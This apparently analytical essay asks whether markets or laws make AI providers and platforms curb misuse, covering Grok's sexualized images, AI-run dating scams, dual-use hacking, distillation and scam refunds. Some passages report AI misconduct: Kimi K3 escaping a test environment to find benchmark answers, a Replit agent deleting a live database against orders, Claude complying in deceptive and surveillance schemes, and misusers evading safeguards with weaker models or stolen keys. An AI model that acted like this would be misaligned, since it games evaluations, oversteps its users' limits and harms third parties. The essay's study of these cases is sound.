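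The Next Web credits Apple with several of the January restrictions, including geoblocks that disabled image generation in certain countries. Regulators were pressing xAI in the same weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Apple or the regulators caused each change. The geoblocks suggest that the law mattered, because a firm worried mainly about its reputation would have little reason to disable image generation only in certain countries. Neither The Next Web nor Conger and colleagues mention advertisers or departing subscribers as a cause of any change.

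Apple helped the victims by rejecting the update, and this is the best evidence here for commercial pressure. No law required Apple to do so, and xAI stood to lose its access to iPhone users. But Apple has its own reputation to protect, and it was under political pressure when it acted, with senators and advocacy groups publicly demanding that it remove the apps.

### The market for nudification apps

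Before Grok, people who wanted such pictures mostly had to look for a specialist service, such as a nudification app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The developers of these apps are selling the misuse itself, so they have no more reason to police it than sellers of romance scam bots do. The larger firms that help the apps reach customers are the ones worth examining.

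The business is profitable but small. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites a Wired report that nudification websites were making millions of dollars and a Mashable report that Apple and Google had hosted dozens of nudification apps. Social networks can also help such services find customers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbor without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes far beyond Grok.

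Apple and Google had little financial reason either to keep nudification apps in their stores or to remove them. Suppose that the apps took in $20 million a year through the two stores, and that Apple and Google kept 30 percent. Their $6 million would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of their combined revenue, so greed is a poor explanation for their tolerance. Meta, by contrast, made billions from scam ads and had something to lose by removing them. Apple and Google also had little to gain from removing the apps, because the people in the pictures were not the people downloading them. When companies have so little at stake, even a modest cost of searching for bad apps is enough to prevent the search, and modest outside pressure can have a large effect.

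The European Union now supplies some of that pressure. Its ban on these systems began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the wording reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), nobody may sell, deploy or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

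The ban also reaches general-purpose AI. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers can't put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company with €3 billion in turnover could be fined up to €210 million, which gives it a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers.

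The size of a fine hardly matters to a website with an anonymous owner, because the fine would be very hard to collect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3, a day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but the websites' owners evidently did not shut them down in advance.

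Even against large companies, a rule works only if regulators enforce it. Vergnolle points out that EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services. X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not decided its case over Grok.

### Rivals that blocked the images and advertisers that left

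Other AI providers restricted such images years before the EU ban. When OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it had removed most explicit pictures from the training data, and at first it barred users from uploading photographs of realistic faces. Vergnolle cites plaintiffs suing xAI, who accuse the company of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". If blocking such images was already the industry standard, most providers had adopted it without a specific law against nudification.

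This is evidence against the view that markets give outsiders no protection. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted to sell to businesses and schools, which would not want a supplier known for fake nudes. These customers were not the victims, but their objections could cost OpenAI money. Providers may also have expected new laws, and making sexual images of children was already a crime in many countries.

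xAI faced the same general market and made a different choice. It had launched a "spicy" mode for Grok's video generator and sold permissiveness as creative freedom. A provider that attracts users by refusing less than its rivals loses part of its appeal when it adds the same safeguards. Competition can therefore push providers in either direction, depending on which customers they are trying to win.

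Advertisers can protect outsiders in the same indirect way, since platforms such as Tumblr have removed content to satisfy them. But advertisers have to withdraw a large share of a platform's income before much changes. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech. Facebook's revenue from July to September was still 22 percent higher than a year earlier, because millions of smaller businesses kept buying ads.

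X depended more on big brands. IBM, Disney and Apple suspended their advertising there in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. Musk responded by telling such advertisers, with an obscenity, not to come back. An owner willing to absorb losses can ignore pressure that would sway an ordinary board. The suspensions may also have weakened the pressure on X in later scandals, since the advertisers most likely to object to Grok's images had less spending left to withdraw.

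### Telling a reputational cost from bad publicity

To judge whether a scandal will change a firm's conduct, an assessor should first look for somebody who has started to take money or access away from the firm. A rejected app update or a cancelled contract is better evidence than a month of headlines. The assessor can then compare the possible loss with the firm's income. If a boycott removes 1 percent of a platform's advertising and other buyers take most of the space, the platform may lose only a fraction of that 1 percent.

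xAI's response also shows that it was worried about bad publicity, which gives a firm a reason to fix the part of a product that journalists can see. It restricted Grok's public account on X before the app and website. Images made in private may never make the news, but they can hurt victims just as much if someone passes them around a school. An assessor should therefore try each request on every version of a product, and try small variations of it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits after it had mostly stopped making bikini pictures.

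X had also not removed all of the images already published. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still available on January 15, a day after X announced its broader restriction.

Safety spending is harder to observe than a promise, but more informative. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. If damage to its reputation had seriously hurt xAI's business, we would expect the company to have enlarged the team after January and kept it larger once press coverage faded.

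The assessor should repeat the tests some months later for the same reason. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented. Testers can check this without hurting anyone by using photos of adult colleagues who have privately agreed to take part. They should also make many attempts, because a model that refuses 20 requests in a row could still be complying with as many as one in seven.

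## Whether an AI provider can see misuse and whether the misuser can go elsewhere

A tester can recognize harmful output from Grok in a single picture because the harm is in the picture itself. Misuse of AI agents is usually harder to recognize, since each step may look like ordinary office work. A provider that does recognize it can close only the accounts on its own service, and the misuser may carry on with another company's model.

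### What a provider can see

When a company hosts a model, everything the model reads and writes passes through the company's systems, including customers' prompts and the model's replies. If the model works as an agent, the company can also see its tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like open a web page, run a command or send an email. The software usually returns the results to the model, so the company can see those too. It also knows how each customer pays, where they connect from and how much they use the model.

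A provider can often learn more by comparing accounts than by reading any one of them. A person who writes 50 affectionate messages a day may be in love, but 300 accounts that share a payment card and send identical instructions probably belong to a business.

A provider can see only what happens on its own systems. For example, it can see an agent write to a dating match, but not whether the match then sends money.

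| What the provider has | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and replies | A plain request for something harmful | A lie told outside the conversation |
| Tool calls | Commands aimed at somebody's network | Whether the network's owner agreed |
| Payment and sign-up details | Stolen cards, or many accounts with one owner | A misuser inside a real customer's account |
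| Patterns across accounts | One scheme repeated thousands of times | The parts of the scheme that run on other companies' models |

The network of fake dating apps that Anthropic found in 2026 shows several of these gaps. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps whose advertisements promised human matches, although about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas. In two weeks in April, over 4,700 personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, a legitimate product. The deception was in what the apps told their users, and no single exchange showed it. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but its reply stayed in character.

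The studio also divided the work between AI providers. Claude held the conversations, a small model from another company suggested replies for the human workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures, so each provider saw only its own part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Providers can see more of the misuse by sharing what they find, as Anthropic did here with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google.

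### Security testers and thieves ask for the same things

Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester and a thief may give an AI agent the same instructions, and the only difference is the tester's contract, which the provider has never seen. Such requests are called dual-use because the same help can serve a good or a bad purpose.

Suppose 1,000 customers use a model to probe computer networks, and 50 of them are criminals while the rest are legitimate security testers. A filter that blocks 90 percent of the criminals and 10 percent of the testers stops 45 criminals and 95 testers. If each tester brings in $500 of profit a month, the provider loses more than $1,000 a month in profit from testers for every criminal it blocks. The blocked testers may also take the rest of their business to a rival.

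Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of venom compounds in search of new painkillers. Some could also lead to substances that paralyze people. Anthropic's filter let the work through by design, because it targets known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. The company later banned the account for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, since a customer's location is much easier to establish than their intent.

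Anthropic concluded that a filter can't separate good from bad intent in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. A provider that checks who its customers are can give a hospital laboratory more freedom than an anonymous account. The provider loses less revenue this way than by refusing everybody, but it still loses customers who won't wait or won't identify themselves.

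A user's record of legitimate security work doesn't rule out misuse. One hacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The hacker had also broken into and extorted the two companies that paid the bounties.

### What the misuse reports contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse of their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological research, conventional weapons and the copying of its models by competitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists seven cases: two scams, four covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) adds a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank.

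Influence operations may be prominent because they have to publish what they write, which makes them easier to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a Russian campaign around a supposed Israeli think tank. Fraud victims, by contrast, rarely know which model generated the messages they received.

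Google's reports concentrate on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described hackers who had moved from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. In May 2026, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers using AI on an industrial scale. That month Google also reported the first attacker it had found with a working exploit, probably developed with AI, for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit.

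Providers learn of misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. A single blocked request for help with a grant application led Anthropic to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. OpenAI learned of the Cambodian scam network through WhatsApp. Google has an unusual advantage because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Mandiant's investigators start from the victim's computers, so they can find attacks that used any company's model.

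Published totals of AI misuse are less common than reports of individual cases. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their work. The analysis covered only bans with enough detail to study, so it doesn't show how many accounts Anthropic closed. Even a full count of bans would not show how much misuse Anthropic failed to stop.

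Anthropic says its published cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That may be because the stronger safeguards on those models work, because misusers prefer cheaper models, or because the misuse is harder to spot. Some of the report's admissions are more informative because they are unflattering to the company. In one surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened.

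The reports are also a poor basis for comparing providers. A company that searches harder for misuse will find more of it and may appear to have the bigger problem, while one that publishes nothing may appear to have none. An assessor could learn more by running the same harmless test accounts on each service, with the provider's permission but without warning its investigators.

### How the misuser pays

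Whether an AI provider gains by closing a misuser's account depends partly on how the misuser pays. In an invented example, the computing for each account costs the provider $50 a month.

| How the misuser pays | What the provider receives | Provider's monthly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flat subscription | $20 | −$30 |
| By usage, with their own money | $100 | $50 |
| By usage, with a stolen card | Nothing once the bank reverses the payment, plus a $15 fee | −$65 |
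| By usage, on a customer's stolen key, and the customer disputes the bill | Nothing | −$50 |

The provider loses money on three of the four accounts, so it has a reason to close them even if it doesn't care about the victims. Only the misuser who pays honestly for each use is worth keeping. Even that $50 may not matter if the provider is short of computing capacity, because it can sell the same capacity to another customer.

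An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use the customer's account. Criminals steal keys to avoid paying, to resell them, and to make their activity look like the real customer's. Anthropic found that hackers had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and that a political hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A provider has a stronger reason to act against attacks that use stolen keys than against the same attacks from accounts the hackers paid for, because the keys' owners are customers who can leave, while the people attacked may not be customers at all.

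A provider has an even stronger reason to stop misuse when it is the victim. In illicit distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk, without permission, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba did this through 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak. Anthropic responded by adding filters against distillation and changing how Claude presents its reasoning. Google (2026) also reported that private companies frequently tried to copy its models. Providers would probably fight illicit distillation even without a law against it, because it helps rivals take their customers.

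Business customers give providers another reason to restrict misuse, as they did for OpenAI's limits on sexual images. Providers also worry about regulation and lawsuits, particularly while it is unclear whether Section 230 protects them.

Growth and privacy give providers reasons to collect less information about their users. A provider that required identity documents at sign-up would lose many new users. Anthropic instead asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of possible abuse, such as use from an unsupported country, and bans the accounts of users who don't provide it. Investigators also need records of past conversations, but some businesses want a service that keeps none. A law firm, for example, has good reasons to ask for this. A provider that agrees may win the contract but lose much of its ability to investigate the account.

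### Where a banned misuser goes

Suppose a provider bans 100 equally active fraudsters. Ten quit, 20 return under new names, and 70 switch to another company's model that makes them a fifth less productive. The group's fraud falls by 24 percent, but the costs it imposes on the provider fall by 80 percent. The provider saves the same amount whether a fraudster quits or moves to a competitor, so it has little commercial reason to care which happens.

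The companies' own reports show misusers both returning after bans and using other providers. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for video models, apparently ones made by other companies.

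Some misusers move to an older model from the same provider. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American company. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. A provider can prevent misusers from switching to its older models by protecting or retiring them, although customers who rely on those models may object.

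Forcing a misuser onto a less capable model is still an improvement. Anthropic's filters limited one bird-flu researcher to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic estimated that Claude's help there was mostly clerical. How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how much better the lost model is than the best one the misuser can still get.

That gap has been substantial. The US standards agency NIST reports a joint American and British test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the tests. A hacker who switched to it from one of those American models would have had a less capable assistant that refused fewer requests.

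### Cheap open models and resold access

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a sharp increase in these attacks since September. The agency attributed their speed, scale and low cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a customer's software uses a model. Much of the hacking software was first built for security testers.

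Open models and resellers both make it harder for providers to police misuse. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can notice the misuse. When someone buys access through a reseller, the model is still hosted, but the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the buyer's. Anthropic found one reseller whose service mixed the traffic of more than a dozen unrelated customers. Banning such a reseller also cuts off any harmless users, and the reseller may have other accounts ready.

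Like the wholesale carriers that robocallers pay, the reseller earns money from misusers and has no dealings with their victims. Sometimes the reseller is another AI company. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic has an interest in publishing this claim because it competes with Moonshot, but it could also see the traffic.

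Misusers can be cheated in this market. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. Criminals also exaggerate how independent they are of the large providers. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private AI built for crime, but which ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source AI tools. Google disabled the accounts linked to this abuse, which hurts any service that depends on them.

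The NCSC's warning doesn't show how many attackers moved to open models because a provider had blocked them. Some probably started with open models because they were cheap. According to the warning, the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of those the agency saw. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now. Where hackers can easily change models, fixing the victims' systems may prevent more harm than more bans, although the victims would have to pay for it.

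### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can't shut off a misuser's copy after release, so it has to act beforehand. Moonshot did so in October 2026 with the successor to Kimi K3. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

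| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so hackers who download it gain far more from the upgrade than they lose from the cuts.

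Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models can do, which is more modest than making the model safe. The cuts succeeded by that standard, because the uncut model would have scored about five points above DeepSeek's and the released one scores about five points below it. But there is a limit to what Moonshot could achieve alone, because a hacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model.

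The restraint seems to have cost Moonshot little. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so most customers would barely notice the cuts. Moonshot also earns nothing directly from people who run the model on their own machines, so it had almost no revenue from abuse to lose. Modest outside pressure could therefore make a difference, as with Apple and Google and the nudification apps.

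Moonshot faced plenty of such pressure. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The release therefore shows that an open-weight developer can restrain itself without giving up much, but it is weak evidence that the market alone would lead one to do so.

### When an unreliable agent harms its own buyer

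The market works much better against agents that make mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeping agent makes a serious error in 2 percent of its tasks and each error costs the buyer $200, for an average of $4 a task. A rival whose agent makes half as many errors saves the buyer $2 a task and can charge up to $2 more. Each provider can therefore earn more by reducing errors, even without a regulator.

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. The customer, a well-known software investor, described this publicly. Replit's chief executive apologized, and within days the company began to separate test databases from live ones. A less prominent customer might have waited longer, but Replit needed all its customers to believe that the agent wouldn't destroy their work.

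Customers have little reason to pay more for an agent that refuses to defraud strangers. A scammer is satisfied with an agent that carries out the scam, and the victims never bought the product. Making agents more reliable also helps scammers, because their agents forget fewer names and message the wrong victim less often. Evidence that AI companies quickly fix faulty agents is therefore of little use in predicting how they will handle misuse.

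Some faults also harm outsiders. If an agent emails a patient's records to the wrong address, the clinic that bought the agent may suffer less than the patient. The provider hears about the fault only if the clinic has its own reason to complain, such as a privacy law.

### Giving agents an identity

A dating platform that finds a fake profile often can't tell whether an AI agent wrote the messages or which provider's model was used, so it can delete the profile but can't ask the provider to close the account behind it. Proposals for agent identity aim to let platforms trace an agent back to its provider. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

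Agents can be identified by cryptographic signatures like those used on email. The provider signs each request that its agent sends to a website with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key and learns which provider runs the agent. OpenAI already signs web requests from its ChatGPT agent this way. The request could also carry an account code that only the provider can match to a customer. If the dating platform received a complaint, it would send the code to the provider, which could close the account and every other profile that the account was running.

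This could change the provider's incentives as well as what it knows. A website could limit all visits from a provider whose signed agents often commit fraud, much as Gmail penalizes bulk-mailing companies. The agents of the provider's honest customers would then stop working on that site, and the harm to strangers would start to cost the provider money.

Commercial incentives alone may produce part of this system. Shops block many automated visitors, so a shopping agent is more useful if shops can recognize it. In October 2025 Visa announced a protocol that lets merchants identify approved shopping agents. A payment network can enforce such a standard effectively because it can refuse the sale. Card networks have cut off sales before, by pressing banks to drop spammers' accounts.

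But the market mainly rewards identifying agents whose owners want them to be recognized. A shop needs to know that an agent has permission to spend its owner's money. It doesn't need a log that would help a stranger trace a fraud committed elsewhere, and many customers would rather nobody kept one. As with robocalls, a valid signature also doesn't show that the purpose is honest. If a criminal uses a stolen key, the agent's identifier will point to the customer it was stolen from, though that customer would at least learn about the theft.

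Agents that run on open-weight models don't have to carry an identifier. Websites could put agents without one through extra checks before letting them open accounts or send messages, which would make fraud slower and more expensive. But websites would first have to recognize that a visitor is an agent, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person. A dating site, for example, can't turn away every visitor without an identifier, because most of them are people.

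## Checking whether the law was doing the work

A copyright owner who finds a pirated film on YouTube can get it taken down by filling in a form, while a shopkeeper falsely accused of fraud in a video has no comparable right. YouTube has the same engineers, advertisers and reputation in both cases, but American law exposes it to damages over the pirated film and mostly shields it from liability for the false accusation.

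An assessor can use pairs like this to separate legal pressure from commercial incentives. The two cases should have different rules but otherwise be as similar as possible. Real pairs always differ in other ways too, so the assessor also has to identify those differences.

### Copyright and defamation on YouTube

In 1998, Congress set up the copyright procedure known as notice and takedown. A copyright owner tells the platform which video infringes, and the platform removes it. If the uploader files a valid objection, YouTube restores the video unless the owner shows within ten business days that it has gone to court. A platform that follows this procedure and closes the accounts of repeat infringers generally owes no damages for what its users upload.

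The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the procedure is optional, but that a platform that ignores it loses this protection. Courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work, so a platform found liable for 10,000 songs could owe from $7.5 million to $1.5 billion.

YouTube's 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022 are weaker evidence that this threat works than they seem. YouTube's own figures contradict Spier and Van Loo's claim that the vast majority of these actions removed content. Nearly all of them came from Content ID, a system that compares uploads with files supplied by film studios, record labels and other large owners. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its views or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue. YouTube reported about 758 million Content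 ID claims in the first half of 2022, and owners chose to collect the revenue in over 90 percent of them. RightsTech's *YouTube Copyright ID Claims Reach a New High* (2023) reports over 826 million claims in the second half.

Most of the 1.5 billion actions were therefore more like licensing than policing, because they kept popular videos online, where YouTube could also earn money from them. Content ID does more than the 1998 law requires, since it looks for matches before anyone complains.

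The law still helps explain why the system exists. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, and YouTube launched Content ID the same year. Studios that couldn't sue would have had much less power to demand a share of the revenue.

Copyright and defamation complaints differ in more than the law that applies to them. Software can check a video against a studio's copy of a film, but it has no reference file for checking whether an accusation is false. Spier and Van Loo add that Hollywood had strong political allies and that its losses were easier to measure. Comparing the two kinds of complaint therefore shows that the law matters, but not how much.

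YouTube lists the "reputation manager" among the common types of people who abuse its copyright form. Reputation managers use the form to try to remove allegedly defamatory videos. They have an obvious reason to disguise their complaint as a copyright claim, because copyright is the complaint that YouTube has a legal reason to act on.

### A test that began in March 2026

A Supreme Court ruling has since weakened the copyright threat. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers whom music companies repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough.

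The law firm Goodwin writes in *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) that the ruling also applies to social media and content platforms. Justice Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the 1998 procedure. Lawyers at another firm, Perkins Coie, expect most companies to keep following it as extra protection (*Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*).

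If YouTube policed copyright because of the law, its policing should now weaken. Content ID is a poor test of this because it makes money, so its claims could keep rising whatever the courts do. *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports that claims rose by 14 percent that year. YouTube's handling of manually filed removal requests would be a better test.

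Cox itself is an even better test. It charges a flat monthly fee, so it loses revenue whenever it disconnects a subscriber, and the record labels are not its customers. If Cox and similar companies stop disconnecting repeat infringers, the old legal threat was probably their main reason. If they continue, the test is less conclusive. Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) notes that the ruling didn't give companies full immunity, and Congress could still respond with a new law.

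### Meta's advertiser checks in Taiwan

Comparing one company across several countries holds more constant, because its software and managers stay the same. Meta documents cited in the Reuters series that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted show that the company could verify every advertiser in any country within six weeks. It decided to do so only where lawmakers required it, which by late 2025 was in a few markets, including Taiwan and Singapore.

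Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time, and its response didn't satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and threatened a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

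The difference was visible from outside Meta. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test ads promising impossible investment returns, Meta's system let him target the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, but not Taiwan or Singapore.

It is harder to say how much fraud the rule prevented. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent and impersonation scam ads by 94 percent. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29 percent.

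Both results could be right. The ministry measured two kinds of scam over about a year, during which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for reports from the public. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification alone, and the ministry has a reason to present its policy as a success, so the 29 percent figure is the better guide to what verification does by itself.

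Many of the blocked ads moved abroad. Scammers often target several countries at once, and when Meta couldn't show an ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often elsewhere. According to one document, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm moved too. This makes Taiwan's rule look less useful globally, but it is strong evidence about Meta's motives, because a company that verified advertisers mainly to keep its users' trust would have had no reason to do so only in Taiwan.

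Meta's documents also show that a voluntary measure can be a response to the law. They describe a "playbook" that begins a year before regulators are likely to act. Meta first offers voluntary verification and asks for time to let it work. Six months later, it makes verification compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers. If regulators still insist on verifying all advertisers, it asks for an extension. Meta's spokesman denied that the company had tried to stall regulation. Even so, an assessor who saw only the voluntary offer might wrongly attribute it to commercial incentives.

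### Making British banks repay scam victims

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money, for instance by posing as a bank or a lover. Because the customer approves the payment, British banks used to have no general duty to refund it. Since October 7, 2024, they have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks can refuse customers who weren't careful enough, unless the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover international payments or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

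A voluntary code had existed since 2019. In 2023 its members repaid 68 percent of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17 percent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. The 17 percent excludes TSB, a bank that hadn't joined the code but repaid about 80 percent under its own refund guarantee. The guarantee suggests that some banks see a commercial advantage in protecting customers.

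The new rule changed some firms' incentives much more than others' because they started from such different positions. The table uses the 2023 averages to show what a £1,000 scam might cost each firm, assuming that victims now get all their money back.

| Firm's position | Likely cost before | Cost under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim's bank, in the voluntary code | £680 | £500 |
| Victim's bank, outside the code | £170 | £500 |
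| Bank that received the money | About £0 | £500 |

If the law was driving the banks' efforts, the second and third rows should show the biggest changes, and they do. Firms outside the code were more likely to report major new investment. One said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in a program that included machine-learning models and delays for risky payments. That firm's losses were about half its forecast. Members of the code mostly refined what they already had, but also strengthened their checks on incoming money, where their liability was new.

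The regulator had also tried publicity, but banks responded much more to having to pay for fraud losses. In October 2023 the regulator began publishing how much fraud the largest banking groups had and how much of the losses they repaid. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few named them as a reason for spending more on prevention. Frontier Economics thought the figures probably had little effect on which bank customers chose.

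### Did the repayment rule reduce fraud?

In the first year of the rule, the monthly value of these scams was about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The firms with the most fraud improved the most. This fits the incentives, but firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without any new rule.

The timing is ambiguous too. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports that losses were already down 18 percent in the first half of 2024, before the rule took effect. Banks may have acted early, since the regulator had published the final rule in December 2023, or the improvement may have had nothing to do with the rule.

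Other policies changed at about the same time. Frontier Economics notes that Britain extended a service that checks a recipient's name to more firms in 2023 and 2024. On October 30, 2024, a law gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments. The repayment rule applied to the whole industry at once, so there were no unaffected banks to compare against.

The 21 percent figure also leaves out many scams that take a long time to be discovered or reported. To keep the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, and romance fraud can also go undetected for a long time. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about schemes like the AI-run dating profiles.

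Banks repaid about £173 million in the first year of the reimbursement rule, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year of new reimbursement rules*. In the 12 months to March 2026 they repaid £249.6 million, and the last quarter's total was the highest since the rule began, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). This could mean scams are rising again, but the early totals were bound to be low because victims were still discovering and reporting scams that had happened after the rule began.

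Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Scams that send money abroad grew by about £39 million a year. Frontier Economics couldn't tell how much of that growth the rule had caused, but if the rule caused all of it, the growth would cancel more than half of the £73 million gain.

The British rule clearly changed what many banks did, but how much fraud it prevented is uncertain.

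### Putting scam losses on platforms

Banks complain that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. Meta pays no share of the refunds, although a British regulator found that its products were involved in 54 percent of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice as much as all other social platforms combined.

In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on payment rules that would make a platform liable to banks that refund fraud victims, if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent content and it had failed to remove it. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that lets the government impose anti-scam duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, and lets victims seek compensation from firms that neglect those duties. Neither measure yet allows a before-and-after comparison like Britain's.

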